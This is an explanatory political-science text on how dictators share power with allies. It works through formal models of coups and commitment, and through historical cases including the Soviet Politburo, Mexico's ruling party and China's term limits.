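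If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins, the other three, who have 12 between them, eliminate him because they know they will be safe with one another afterwards. Acemoglu and his co-authors liken him to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, whom the other Soviet leaders removed in 1953, a few months after Stalin died. But if a fifth person with a power of 20, representing Stalin, is also present, nobody is eliminated. Removing him would take all four of the others, and the person with 10 will not help because he would be next. The numbers were chosen to fit the case, so the example is an illustration and not a test, but it shows how mutual fear can hold a coalition together without an enforcer.

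### How many allies must defect?

In Boix and Svolik's model of the threat of removal, all the political power in a country adds up to 1. The ruler holds a share λ (lambda), and notables hold the rest. Notables have real influence in their own localities, but none of them matters much alone at the national level. A coalition needs a share of at least κ (kappa), the power threshold, to govern. A ruler with more than κ can govern alone. Any other ruler recruits allies who together hold just enough power to reach the threshold, κ − λ, because he has to pay each one.

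A challenger who wants to govern without the ruler needs κ as well. The notables whom the ruler left out hold 1 − κ, and the formula assumes, rather generously, that the challenger can count on all of them. He must find the remaining 2κ − 1 among the ruler's own allies. Dividing this by the power that all the allies hold gives the fraction of them who must defect for a coup to succeed:

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

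Suppose that all power adds up to ten points and a coalition needs six to rule (κ = 0.6). A ruler with two points (λ = 0.2) recruits allies with four, and notables with the other four stay outside. A challenger backed by all the outsiders needs two more points to reach six, so half of the ruler's allies must defect. A ruler with three points recruits allies with only three points, and the challenger needs two of those three, or 67 per cent. A ruler with four points recruits allies with two, and the challenger needs both.

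A weak ruler is in danger partly because he has so many allies. The challenger always has to win over two points, and the larger coalition gives the challenger more people to choose from.

The model covers only rulers with four points or fewer, because Boix and Svolik assume that some coalition could govern without the ruler. A ruler with five points still needs an ally, since governing takes six. But the other notables have only five points between them, so they cannot form a government without him even if they all unite. They might still be able to paralyse the country by refusing to work.

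### What a plotter has to guess

Allies with enough power to remove the ruler may still not do so, because each must decide whether to join the challenger, and the best choice depends on what the others do. In the model, an ally who stays loyal receives a payment b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins the challenger receives the reward the challenger has offered, minus a punishment r if the coup fails.

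Suppose that b and r are both 0.5, on a scale where 1 would be a payment in proportion to the ally's power, and that everyone knows the challenger is offering 0.8. If enough of an ally's colleagues join the coup, he gets 0.8 by joining and nothing by staying loyal. If they stay loyal, he gets 0.3 by joining and 0.5 by staying loyal. Each ally should therefore do what he expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but do better to catch a hare alone if they doubt one another. A successful coup and no coup are both reasonable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen.

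Boix and Svolik get a definite answer by making the allies less well informed. Plotters have to talk in secret, so each ally hears of the offer through a private channel and forms a slightly different estimate of what it is worth. He does not know how tempting the others find it. The model now has only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by acting differently. Each ally joins if the reward he expects exceeds

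s* = ρ*(r + b)

This comes from the case of an ally who is exactly undecided between staying loyal and joining the coup, and who estimates the chance that the coup will fail as p. Loyalty is worth p × b to him, because he gets his payment, b, only if the ruler survives. Joining is worth the expected reward, s, minus p × r. The two are equal when s = p(r + b).

The remaining quantity is p. The undecided ally cannot tell whether his estimate is higher or lower than his colleagues', so he considers every turnout from none to all equally likely. The coup fails if the share of allies who join is below ρ*, so he puts the chance of failure at ρ*. For example, if two-thirds of the allies must defect for the coup to succeed, he thinks it has a two-thirds chance of failing.

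The table shows the result for κ = 0.6 and r = 0.5.

| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Allies' joint share (κ − λ) | Allies who must defect (ρ*) | Reward needed if the ruler pays 0.5 | Reward needed if he pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Doubling the ruler's own share from 0.2 to 0.4 also doubles the reward a challenger has to offer. The last column shows that if the ruler cheats and stops paying his allies, a challenger can win them over for half as much.

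A ruler can make up for low pay with harsh punishment, because only the sum of the two matters. Boix and Svolik suggest that his choice may depend on which is cheaper, and that the cheaper option may differ between military and civilian regimes and between richer and poorer countries.

The ruler does not know what a challenger will offer either, so he has to think in probabilities. A coup is certain to succeed if even the lowest possible offer is above the threshold, and certain to fail if even the highest is below it. A misprint in the working paper's fifth equation reverses these two cases.

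The rewards in the table are probably too low, because a rebel in the model keeps the challenger's reward, minus the punishment, even when the coup fails. Boix and Svolik defend this by suggesting that someone might rather be second in command of a movement in exile than serve a ruler who pays him very little. That must be true of some people, but failed plotters often end up in prison or dead. If failed rebels got only the punishment, and the ruler paid 0.5, the same calculation would give required rewards of 1 in the first row and 2 in the second. In the third row, where every ally has to join, no reward would be enough.

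The challenger's own commitment problem makes his task even harder, because he too may drop his supporters once he is in power. Selectorate theory, as Gehlbach and colleagues set it out, uses this to explain why insiders stay loyal to rulers who treat them badly. Suppose a ruler needs 10 supporters out of 100 eligible people, and a challenger would choose his final 10 afresh after winning. The ruler's supporters already know they are included, while someone who defects has a one in ten chance of being chosen by the challenger. The challenger must therefore promise ten times what the ruler pays.

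### Suspicion in a bad year

Much of a dictatorship's business is secret, and the ruler knows more than his allies about how much there is to share. The model so far has assumed that the allies know whether he is cheating them. Boix and Svolik add secrecy by making the benefits of governing worth 1 in a good year and nothing in a crisis, and letting only the ruler see which kind of year it is. He tells his allies which it is, truthfully or not, and pays them.

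An ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the money never came in or the ruler kept it. If the allies accepted a bad year as an excuse, the ruler would claim one every year and keep the money. They must therefore consider backing a challenger whenever they go unpaid, whatever the reason. This sometimes leads to a coup, though there may be no challenger whose offer is good enough.

If the threat of a coup stops the ruler from cheating, his allies go unpaid only in truly bad years, and they know this. They still have to act on the threat, because he would start cheating if they excused him whenever he was probably honest. As long as the bargain holds, every coup in the model is against a ruler who kept his word. If one year in five is bad and coups succeed half the time, he has a one in ten chance each year of losing office over a shortfall he did not cause.

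A ruler who cheats his allies once saves all their pay but risks losing everything he could expect from staying in office. He keeps his word if the pay he would save is no greater than the chance of a successful coup multiplied by the value of his future in power. An impatient ruler is more likely to cheat because he cares less about that future. Frequent crises also make cheating more likely, because a ruler who may soon be removed for cheating, even if he has kept his word, has less of a future in office to protect.

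A ruler's growing strength has an ambiguous overall effect on power-sharing, as Boix and Svolik concede in a footnote. They predict that power-sharing will break down if he gains too much power, because his allies' threat stops being credible. But a stronger ruler also has fewer allies to pay, so he gains less by cheating them. In the table, the allies' joint share, and so the money at stake, falls by half between the first row and the last. The prediction is most likely to hold for a ruler who has grown stronger while still owing the same people the same amounts, or for one who has more than four of the ten points, so that nobody can replace him.

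The Presidium members who tried to unseat Khrushchev in 1957 acted on a similar suspicion, though about their careers rather than money. According to Boix and Svolik, they feared that his moves against Stalin's legacy and his growing habit of acting alone were the first steps towards getting rid of several of them. They did lose their positions, but only after they had tried to remove him, so it is impossible to tell whether their original suspicion was correct.

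The model also has some statistical support. In Boix and Svolik's data, recessions raise the risk of a coup, although the estimates are only marginally significant. More precise estimates would still be weak support, because officers may blame a ruler for mismanaging the economy without suspecting him of hiding money, and unpaid soldiers may be easier to recruit. A better test would compare regimes where the allies can inspect the accounts with regimes where they cannot. If recessions lead to coups because the accounts are secret, a recession should be much less dangerous to a ruler whose allies can see that the treasury is empty.

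### Power or shared expectations?

In the stag hunt, the outcome depended on what the allies expected of one another. Boix and Svolik use private information to remove this indeterminacy, but Myerson treats it as a basic fact about political power. People make sacrifices for a leader only if they expect enough others to do the same, so an aspiring leader can fail simply because everyone expects him to. Custom and accident often determine which leader people expect others to support. Myerson cites Tacitus, who reported that warriors in ancient Germany would serve a boy if he had inherited the leadership. The boy had no strength of his own, but each warrior knew that the others would follow him.

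Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Bashar al-Asad may have been one in 2000 because he was the late president's son. But he also inherited his father's coalition, so his succession does not show that being the obvious choice was enough to win him power.

Boix and Svolik accept that expectations could work this way in principle, but doubt that expectations usually determine whether a coup happens or succeeds, because the stakes are so high. They think allies look at hard facts, such as who holds how much power and how well the ruler pays. But high stakes can also make expectations matter more, because a general who could be shot for joining a failed coup has every reason to care what the other generals will do.

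The model also relies on expectations more than this reply suggests. It has a single equilibrium only because it assumes that failed rebels keep their reward, so a generous enough offer would tempt an ally to join even a coup that was sure to fail. Without that assumption, no ally would want to rebel alone. Universal loyalty would be a stable outcome whatever the challenger promised, and whether allies rebelled would again depend on what they expected each other to do. Boix and Svolik also note that when no rebellion is under way, no ally has a reason to consider a challenger as long as the others do not. The allies therefore need a shared understanding that they should start looking for a challenger when a payment is missed.

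However, if the ruler has five of the ten points, the country's other notables cannot govern without him, even if they all expect one another to rebel. The balance of power limits which rulers their allies can replace, and expectations may decide which of those rulers they do replace.

The evidence that expectations matter is strongest for military coups. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) used 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It found that plotters tended to succeed when they could appear to be in control and certain to win. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two more familiar ideas, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. A review in Australian Outlook describes the plotters' technique, which Singh calls "making a fact".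 They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, and officers who do not want to be on the losing side then join too.

The same review notes that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This finding is consistent with both views, because a general can more easily make victory look inevitable than a captain can, but he also commands more troops. Singh's cases include only coups that were attempted, so they are good evidence on how a coup succeeds once it has begun, but much weaker evidence on whether the threat of one restrains a ruler.

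Shared history might also matter, because people who have fought together know what to expect of each other. *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, which covers African regimes from 1960 to 2017, gives this as part of the reason that regimes founded by victorious rebels were durable. These regimes had fewer coups than other dictatorships and seldom broke down, even though they more often had a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion, who could have been a threat. But the rebels had also replaced the old state army with their own, which removed one obvious source of coups. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison how much of the regimes' durability was due to trust.

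Stalin's rule does not decide between the two explanations either. Boix and Svolik think his inner circle obeyed him because of the power he had gathered by the end of the purges of 1936–38, while Myerson explains such tyrannies by the suspicion that keeps courtiers from uniting against their ruler. When Stalin's health declined and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. Boix and Svolik attribute these meetings to power becoming more equal. But his absence also let his colleagues talk to each other, which Myerson would have expected to matter.

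Telling the two views apart would require cases in which chance changed either the balance of power or the allies' expectations, but not both. If two groups of officers commanded similar forces, but a broken transmitter kept one group off the radio, a difference in their success would favour Myerson's view. If a ruler suddenly lost a foreign patron's arms and money, and then treated his allies better even though they could talk no more freely than before, that would favour Boix and Svolik's.

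Neither view fully explains why allies with the power to stop a ruler sometimes fail to do so, which is the question *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) addresses. One possible reason is that resistance is dangerous for those who take part, but the whole coalition benefits if it succeeds. When many allies could help restrain the ruler, each may prefer to leave it to the others. Ten generals might therefore be less of a threat than three with the same combined power. Boix and Svolik's formula leaves this out because it includes the allies' power but not their number.

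The balance of power is also hard to observe separately from expectations. Boix and Svolik admit that it is extremely difficult to measure directly. They count the 1957 struggle in favour of their model because the participants weighed the strength of the two camps and their own prospects under each leader, and wanted to be on the winning side. But Myerson's account predicts that last motive equally well. When Semichastny replaced Khrushchev's bodyguards in 1964, his power lay largely in his officers' obedience, and each officer presumably obeyed partly because he expected the others to.

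## Can parties, councils and legislatures bind a dictator?

Most dictatorships have bodies that appear to share power with the ruler. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* reports that, between 1946 and 2010, ruling parties existed in about 73 per cent of years of autocratic rule and legislatures in about 78 per cent. Many dictators also govern with a smaller group, such as a politburo or a military council. No court forces a ruler to respect these bodies, so it is unclear why he would want one or why his allies would value a seat on it.

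### What allies learn from a regular meeting

In Boix and Svolik's model, allies who go unpaid consider a coup because they suspect the ruler of cheating. If they sit on a council that reviews the accounts, they can see when the treasury is empty and have no reason to rebel. An honest ruler then no longer risks his office in a bad year. This makes his future in office more valuable to him, so he has more to lose by cheating.

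Fixed rules make it easy to notice when a ruler lies to the council or stops convening it. If a committee meets every Thursday and always sees the budget before it takes effect, all its members will notice a cancelled meeting on the same day. A ruler who consults allies as he pleases can drop one without alerting the rest. Boix and Svolik assume for simplicity that the institution reveals everything. No real politburo does, but they expect an imperfect institution to work in much the same way as long as all the allies have the same information.

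A party can also help by controlling careers. Magaloni argues that members have reason to stay loyal if the party decides who becomes a governor, judge or minister, because loyal members can then expect better posts over time. This works only if the party really controls the appointments and its members expect it to last.

### Two notables and a secret

Myerson's model, as Gehlbach and colleagues simplify it, explains why it matters whether each ally can see how the ruler treats the others. A ruler faces two successive challenges and relies on two notables to help him defeat them. Helping lowers a notable's payoff by 1 each time. The ruler is certain to survive a challenge if both notables help, survives with probability p if only one does, and falls if neither does. Surviving both challenges is worth 2 to him and 1.2 to each notable. If he falls, nobody receives anything more.

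Helping twice costs a notable 2 and brings her only 1.2, so she needs a wage of 0.8. The ruler pays it after the first challenge, when she has already helped him. If he pays both notables, he keeps 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

Suppose p is 0.7 and each notable sees only her own pay. The ruler can pay one and cheat the other. The cheated notable stops helping, but the paid one assumes that her colleague was paid too, so she helps again. The ruler has a 70 per cent chance of getting 2, which is worth 1.4. After paying one wage of 0.8, he expects 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 he would keep by paying both, so he cheats. Both notables can work this out beforehand, so they refuse to help him and he falls at the first challenge.

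Now suppose he creates a council in which each notable can see what the other receives. If he cheats one, the other knows that she would face the second challenge alone. A 70 per cent chance of 1.2 is worth 0.84, which is less than the cost of helping, so she stops helping him too. Because the council makes it easier for his supporters to abandon him together, the ruler gains nothing by cheating. He therefore pays both, they both help him, and he is safer and keeps 0.4.

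The council makes this difference only for rulers of middling strength.

| Chance of surviving with one notable's help (p) | Ruler's gain if he pays both | Best gain from cheating if each sees only her own pay | Best gain from cheating if they see each other's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A ruler with p of 0.6 or less depends so heavily on both notables that he pays them even in secret. Above about 0.83, a notable does better to help at the second challenge even if she is unpaid and alone, so neither can credibly threaten to stop helping. Through a council, the notables would learn that he had cheated them, but they would still help him. They would foresee this, so a ruler with p this high needs some other way to win their help at the start.

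Even in the middle range, the notables might not carry out their threat. After the ruler has cheated one of them, the two would still gain 0.2 each if both helped him again, and nothing if both stopped. He could point this out to them. They could use a council to agree either to punish him or to forgive him, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

### The Politburo under Stalin and Khrushchev

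In Myerson's model, a council is useless if its members cannot threaten the ruler. Boix and Svolik reach the same conclusion and use the Soviet Politburo as an example, because its written rules hardly changed while how it worked changed completely. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, its members made the main decisions together and generally followed formal rules on membership, agendas and procedure. Stalin came out of the purges strong enough to rule alone. He then made decisions with four to eight colleagues, depending on who was in favour, often late at night and without any record, and he could add or expel anyone without a vote.

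During the Second World War, Stalin had to let his associates run their parts of the government more freely. When the war ended, he attacked several of them personally to restore his control. In his last years, when he was often ill and away, colleagues who met without him set up committees with fixed members, duties and agendas. These became the basis for the collective leadership that followed his death in 1953. Both episodes fit the idea that formal rules return when power becomes more equal, although they involve the same few men.

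The revived system faced its hardest test in June 1957, when seven of the Presidium's eleven full members, led by Georgy Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, tried to remove Khrushchev. He replied that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev.

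Party rules helped Khrushchev in 1957 by giving him a respectable reason to reject a majority vote and appeal to the larger Central Committee. But he also needed Zhukov's aircraft and the support of the security services. Without them, his opponents might have replaced him before the Central Committee could meet. In 1964, the plotters summoned the Central Committee themselves.

Boix and Svolik argue that collective leadership was open enough for members to notice when a leader tried to get around its rules. This openness probably helped Khrushchev's colleagues notice that he was acting alone more often. In theory, their ability to notice should also have discouraged him. But he kept announcing policies without their agreement until they removed him, so the institution seems to have done more to help his allies detect violations than to restrain him.

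The men who tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 were not executed. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov was sent to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Milder punishment makes politics less frightening for everyone near the top, but in Boix and Svolik's model it also makes it easier to recruit people for the next plot.

### Mexico's single terms

In the first four decades after independence in 1821, Mexico had more than fifty presidents, or about one every nine months. Violent struggles over the presidency continued after the revolution that began in 1910. In 1920 generals overthrew President Venustiano Carranza after he backed a civilian to succeed him. In 1923 half the army joined a revolt over the next succession. In 1928 an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, who had just won a second term as president.

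Obregón's death left no general strong enough to take power easily. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, called for Mexico to stop being a "one-man country". He barred the top generals from running for president, and in March 1929 he brought the main parties and regional leaders into a single party, later renamed the Institutional Revolutionary Party. About a quarter of the army rebelled at once and lost. According to Boix and Svolik, this was the last insurrection in Mexican politics.

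Calles expected to go on directing the presidents who followed him, but in 1936 one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, had him flown into exile in the United States. From Cárdenas on, each president served one six-year term, in effect chose his successor, and left office. The party held the presidency until 2000.

A Mexican president had extraordinary control over appointments, so the ruling party did fairly little to restrain him during his six-year term. Its main effect was to make him leave when it ended. No president could build a following that would outlast his term, and an ambitious politician who had missed out under one president had less reason to risk a coup because he could hope to do better under the next.

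Boix and Svolik credit institutions with ending Mexico's cycle of coups. The timing supports them, but the party's founding also coincided with the defeat of the most rebellious quarter of the army. We cannot tell from one case how much of the later calm came from the rules and how much from the absence of the rebellious generals.

### China's two-term limit

The Communist Party's leading bodies did not bind Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 until his death in 1976. His first intended successor, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Deng Xiaoping, who became the dominant leader after Mao, was purged twice during Mao's last decade.

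Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, describe the changes Deng promoted. The Politburo's Standing Committee, a handful of top leaders, began meeting weekly in the 1980s, and the full Politburo met monthly from 1987. The party's general secretary had to report on the Standing Committee's work to the Politburo, and on the Politburo's work to the much larger Central Committee. The 1982 constitution also limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms.

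Deng did not feel bound by these arrangements. He and other party elders pushed out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, though he never held that post himself. The rules worked better once the elders had died. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 and the presidency in 2003, though he chaired the military commission until 2004. His successor, Hu Jintao, handed over all three posts within a few months in 2012 and 2013.

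In the first five years after Xi Jinping succeeded Hu, an anti-corruption campaign brought down several powerful men who might have opposed him. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi began a third term as general secretary in 2022 and as president in 2023. The general secretary and the chairman of the military commission hold most of the power, but only custom had limited their terms, so Xi did not need a constitutional amendment to keep those posts.

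China's Politburo still meets regularly. Deng's reforms had required the general secretary to report to its members, but under rules adopted in 2017, they submit a written report on their work to Xi every year. As with Stalin's Politburo, someone who checked only whether the body existed would miss this change.

The order of events fits Boix and Svolik's theory, since Xi gained power over his colleagues before the term limit was removed. But some senior officials may have wanted a stronger leader after Hu, whose last year in office included a scandal over the Politburo member Bo Xilai. We would expect a nearly unanimous vote whether the delegates agreed with Xi or feared him. Kim and Sudduth report that scholars of China agree that Deng's reforms kept any one person from accumulating power, but the works they cite for this claim were published in 2008 and 2010, before Xi took office.

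### Do dictators with institutions face fewer coups?

In a working paper, Boix and Svolik compare dictators with and without legislatures, using records of legislatures from 1950 to 1999. Those with a legislature stayed in office for 8.47 years on average, and those without one for 6.06. Boix and Svolik also estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about one-eighth of what it would be without one, holding constant other factors such as income and the type of dictatorship.

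Legislatures probably do not cause all of this difference. Boix and Svolik find that dictators who took power in a coup tend to close legislatures, and such rulers may be in more danger for other reasons. A ruler who already feels safe may also be more willing to let a legislature meet.

The paper also tests whether legislatures depend on the balance of power, using two indirect measures. The first is export diversity. A dictator whose country depends on one export can control the money at its source, so he should need fewer allies. If he has no legislature, his chance of creating one in a given year is about 1 in 28 (3.6 per cent), compared with 1 in 8 in a highly diversified economy. The second is the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped supporting many client regimes. This roughly doubled the chance in single-export countries, to 6.9 per cent.

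Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. But oil, the most obvious example of wealth that a ruler can control at its source, had no clear effect. After 1990, Western governments gave dictators another reason to set up democratic-looking bodies.

Kim and Sudduth separate two kinds of coup that most studies combine. A reshuffling coup replaces the ruler but keeps the same group in power, as when Argentine officers replaced one junta leader with another in 1970. A regime-change coup replaces the whole group, as when Libyan officers overthrew their king in 1969. Their data on 118 countries between 1946 and 2010 contain 117 reshuffling attempts and 193 regime-change attempts. Dictatorships with parties and legislatures had fewer reshuffling attempts, after controlling for income, growth, population, the ruler's military background and the time since the last coup. Regime-change attempts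 were about as likely with these institutions as without them.

This pattern makes sense if institutions work by giving allies a say. A minister on the party's executive committee can complain there, but a captain in a provincial barracks has no seat, and seeing others with one may make him angrier. When Kim and Sudduth combine the two kinds of attempt, parties have a statistically significant effect but legislatures do not, a much weaker result than Boix and Svolik's eightfold reduction. Sorting attempts into the two kinds is also partly a matter of judgement, because researchers have to decide what the plotters of a failed coup would have done if they had won.

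Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, argue that parties might reduce coups by giving a ruler civilian support against rival officers. A ruler brought to power by soldiers may be willing to share power with them but unable to trust their promises, because senior officers cannot always control their juniors. Military rulers in Benin in the 1960s kept bringing different factions into government but were repeatedly overthrown by other officers. Mathieu Kérékou, who took power in 1972, began building a party two years later and put six close friends in its politburo. With civilian support, he removed his most dangerous rivals from their commands and stayed in power until 1990.

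A united army can stop a ruler from founding a party. When General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla tried to found one in Colombia in the 1950s, more than a hundred angry officers met with him for several hours, and he dropped the plan. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power and credibly threaten one who does not, so the ruler does best to consult them.

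In three-quarters of the regimes that created a party after seizing power, the dictator or a close relative led it. Geddes and colleagues also find that military rulers consulted other officers less once they had such a party. Even so, regimes that created a party after taking power had a 4.5 per cent chance of collapsing in an average year, compared with 10.1 per cent for dictatorships without a party. The chance was 3.8 per cent where the party had begun by contesting elections and 1.9 per cent where it had begun by leading an insurgency.

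The evidence that these new parties prevent coups is weaker. Coup attempts succeeded 22 per cent of the time against regimes that had created a party and nearly 29 per cent of the time against those that never had one. In the main statistical models, only the results for all attempts, including failed ones, are significant even at the lenient 10 per cent level. As in Kim and Sudduth's study, the reduction appears in reshuffling coups but not in regime-change coups.

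A low rate of coups can therefore mean that a party protects the ruler's allies well enough for them to trust him, or that he has used the party to make them harmless. The party's origin gives some indication of which. Dictators controlled appointments to the party's executive committee in 45 per cent of the regimes where they had created the party, but in 28 per cent of those where the party was older. Magaloni suggests that a ruler hands over appointments to win his allies' trust. Geddes and colleagues doubt this, because handing them over shortens his own time in power, and think he does so only when he is too weak to refuse. They treat Mexico as a notable exception among parties founded by those already in power. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers the world from 1940 to 2015, finds that sitting dictators created only a minority of ruling parties.

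### Offices and guns

Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic for thirty-one years, made officials sign undated letters of resignation before they took up their posts. They had salaries and titles, but he could dismiss them whenever he liked. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that such an arrangement is not power-sharing because, by their definition, a ruler must share the spoils and also shift power in a way that makes it hard for him to take them back. Without that shift in power, he is only paying people, as Saudi Arabia does when it gives its citizens jobs in return for staying out of politics.

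This is a fair objection to much of the statistical work, which records whether a party or legislature exists but not whether anyone in it could resist the ruler. Meng and colleagues also describe a Catch-22. A ruler in a country with weak institutions might want to reassure his allies by giving them a role in a parliament or court, but they know he could easily close it, so they have little reason to believe him. Strong institutions can also deter him from sharing power, if he fears that one concession will lead to others he never intended.

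Where institutions are weak, allies need the means to use force to defend their share of power. A council can help them use it together, which is how Meng and colleagues interpret Myerson's model. The ruler can also give an ally control of force directly, for example by appointing a defence minister instead of keeping the post himself. The minister deals with the top commanders, so he and his friends could stage a coup if the ruler tried to dismiss him.

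Elites given a share of power could also stage a coup without being provoked. A 1979 peace agreement in Chad gave the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry to three warring groups. The defence minister turned his troops on the government and had won by 1982. Paine (2024) builds a formal model of this danger in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, in which every permanent concession also improves the opposition's chances in a revolt.

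Suppose a country is worth 100 and fighting over it would destroy 20. If the ruler has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, he can expect 48 from a fight and his rival can expect 32. Both would prefer an even split, which would give them 50 each. But if sharing power raises the rival's chance of winning to 70 per cent, he could then expect 56 from a fight and would no longer settle for 50. The ruler would have to give him at least 56 and keep at most 44, which is less than the 48 he can expect by fighting now. So the ruler refuses to share, even though this provokes a revolt. The even split fails because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use his new strength.

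In Paine's model, giving a rival more strength can also make a power-sharing deal last when the ruler could otherwise go back on it. This works only if the strength helps the rival defend his share more than it helps him seize the rest, and if the ruler is still willing to give it to him. In Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often. Many rulers therefore keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

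## How do some dictators free themselves from their allies?

A ruler who keeps the defence ministry for himself withholds one source of power from his allies. Some rulers go further and take back the posts, budgets and commands their allies already hold, until no ally is strong enough to object. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models how this can happen. He distinguishes contested autocracies, where the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, from established autocracies, where the ruler has become too strong for them to do so. Political scientists use the term personalization for the process that turns a contested autocracy into an established one, as the ruler takes over appointments, decisions and the security forces at his allies' expense.

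The Soviet Union was sometimes an oligarchy and sometimes a dictatorship, though the same party ruled throughout. Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who makes this division and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. Khrushchev led a contested autocracy, since his colleagues could remove him and did.

### Seizures that allies cannot be sure of

The ruler of a contested autocracy has many chances to take a little more power. He can send an ally's protégé to a distant province, or settle a question that the council used to decide. Any of these moves may be innocent. The protégé may have been incompetent, for example, but the allies cannot tell whether that is why he was sent away. They could respond with a coup, but a coup is dangerous and may fail, so they do not want to stage one over a false alarm.

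A hypothetical example shows how this doubt helps the ruler. Suppose his allies think there is a 30 per cent chance that he is seizing power this year. Suspicious dismissals happen in 80 per cent of the years when he is seizing power and in 40 per cent of the years when he is not. In 100 such years, the allies would see suspicious dismissals in 24 years when he was seizing power and in 28 when he was not. After seeing a suspicious dismissal, they should put the chance at 24 in 52, or 46 per cent.

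Suppose also that the allies receive 50 of the regime's 100 units of money, and that a seizure of power by the ruler would cut this to 30. A coup would bring them 70 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so with a 55 per cent chance of success it is worth 38.5 on average. If they were certain that the ruler was seizing power, they would rebel, because 38.5 is more than 30. But if they put the chance of a seizure at 46 per cent, waiting is worth about 40.8, so they wait. If the ruler was in fact seizing power, the allies now have less money and he has more of his own men in important posts, which makes the next coup less likely to succeed.

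| Allies' share now | Share after another seizure | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup | Value of waiting if they are certain of the seizure | Value of waiting if they are 46% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 55% | 38.5 | 30 | 40.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 35% | 24.5 | 20 | 25.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 20% | 14 | 15 | 17.7 |

In the first two rows, the allies hold back only because they are unsure of a seizure. In the third, they would tolerate one even if they were certain of it, so the autocracy has become established. In this example, the allies look only one step ahead. More far-sighted allies would also take later seizures into account and would rebel sooner.

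The allies would also rebel if the evidence were clearer. If suspicious dismissals happened in only 10 per cent of innocent years, the allies would be 77 per cent sure after seeing one. Waiting in the first row would then be worth 34.5, which is less than a coup. The early steps are therefore the most dangerous for the ruler. Suppose he needs five seizures to become safe, and the risk of removal is 50 per cent at the first, then 40, 30, 20 and 10. His chance of surviving all five is 15 per cent. If he has survived the first three, his chance of surviving the last two is 72 per cent.

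This is why many dictators could become established autocrats but few do. It could also explain why dictators' time in office varies so much. In Svolik's data, the median dictator lasted about three and a half years, whereas Muammar Qaddafi ruled Libya for forty-two. However, tenures would also vary if some rulers were stronger from the start. The weak ones would fall early, and the survivors would appear to have grown safer with time. To tell these explanations apart, we need to look at what rulers did to their allies while in office.

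### Stalin's rise

The Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its general secretary in April 1922. Svolik quotes the historian Ronald Suny, who described Stalin early in his career as "an obscure associate of more radiant revolutionaries". The most prominent of these was probably Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army. Stalin's new post gave him political influence, although it looked like office work. His staff assigned officials to jobs across the country, and those officials influenced who attended the party congresses that elected the Central Committee.

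In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin, by then seriously ill, dictated a letter warning that Stalin had gathered immense power and proposing to move him to another job. Senior party members heard the letter in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of the most prominent members of the Politburo, argued for keeping Stalin because they were more afraid of Trotsky. They and Stalin forced Trotsky out as head of the army in January 1925.

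By the end of that year, Zinoviev and Kamenev had changed their minds. Kamenev told a party congress that Stalin could not unite the party's leaders, and the delegates shouted him down. He and Zinoviev then joined forces with Trotsky, but Stalin had found new allies in Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky. With their support, he had all three opponents expelled from the party in late 1927.

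A few months later Stalin fell out with Bukharin over the use of force to collect grain from peasants. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev and warned him how dangerous Stalin had become, but Stalin already had a majority in the Politburo. Bukharin lost his seat there in November 1929, and Rykov lost his, along with the premiership, at the end of 1930.

Stalin's rise fits the main steps of Svolik's model. At first, his colleagues had the power to stop him but misread what he was doing. By the time Bukharin understood, a challenge had little chance of success. But secrecy played a smaller part than the model might suggest. The expulsions were public, and Lenin's letter was an unusually clear warning. Stalin's colleagues mainly misjudged who the next victim would be. Each dispute also concerned real policy questions, so some who sided with Stalin were probably voting for his programme.

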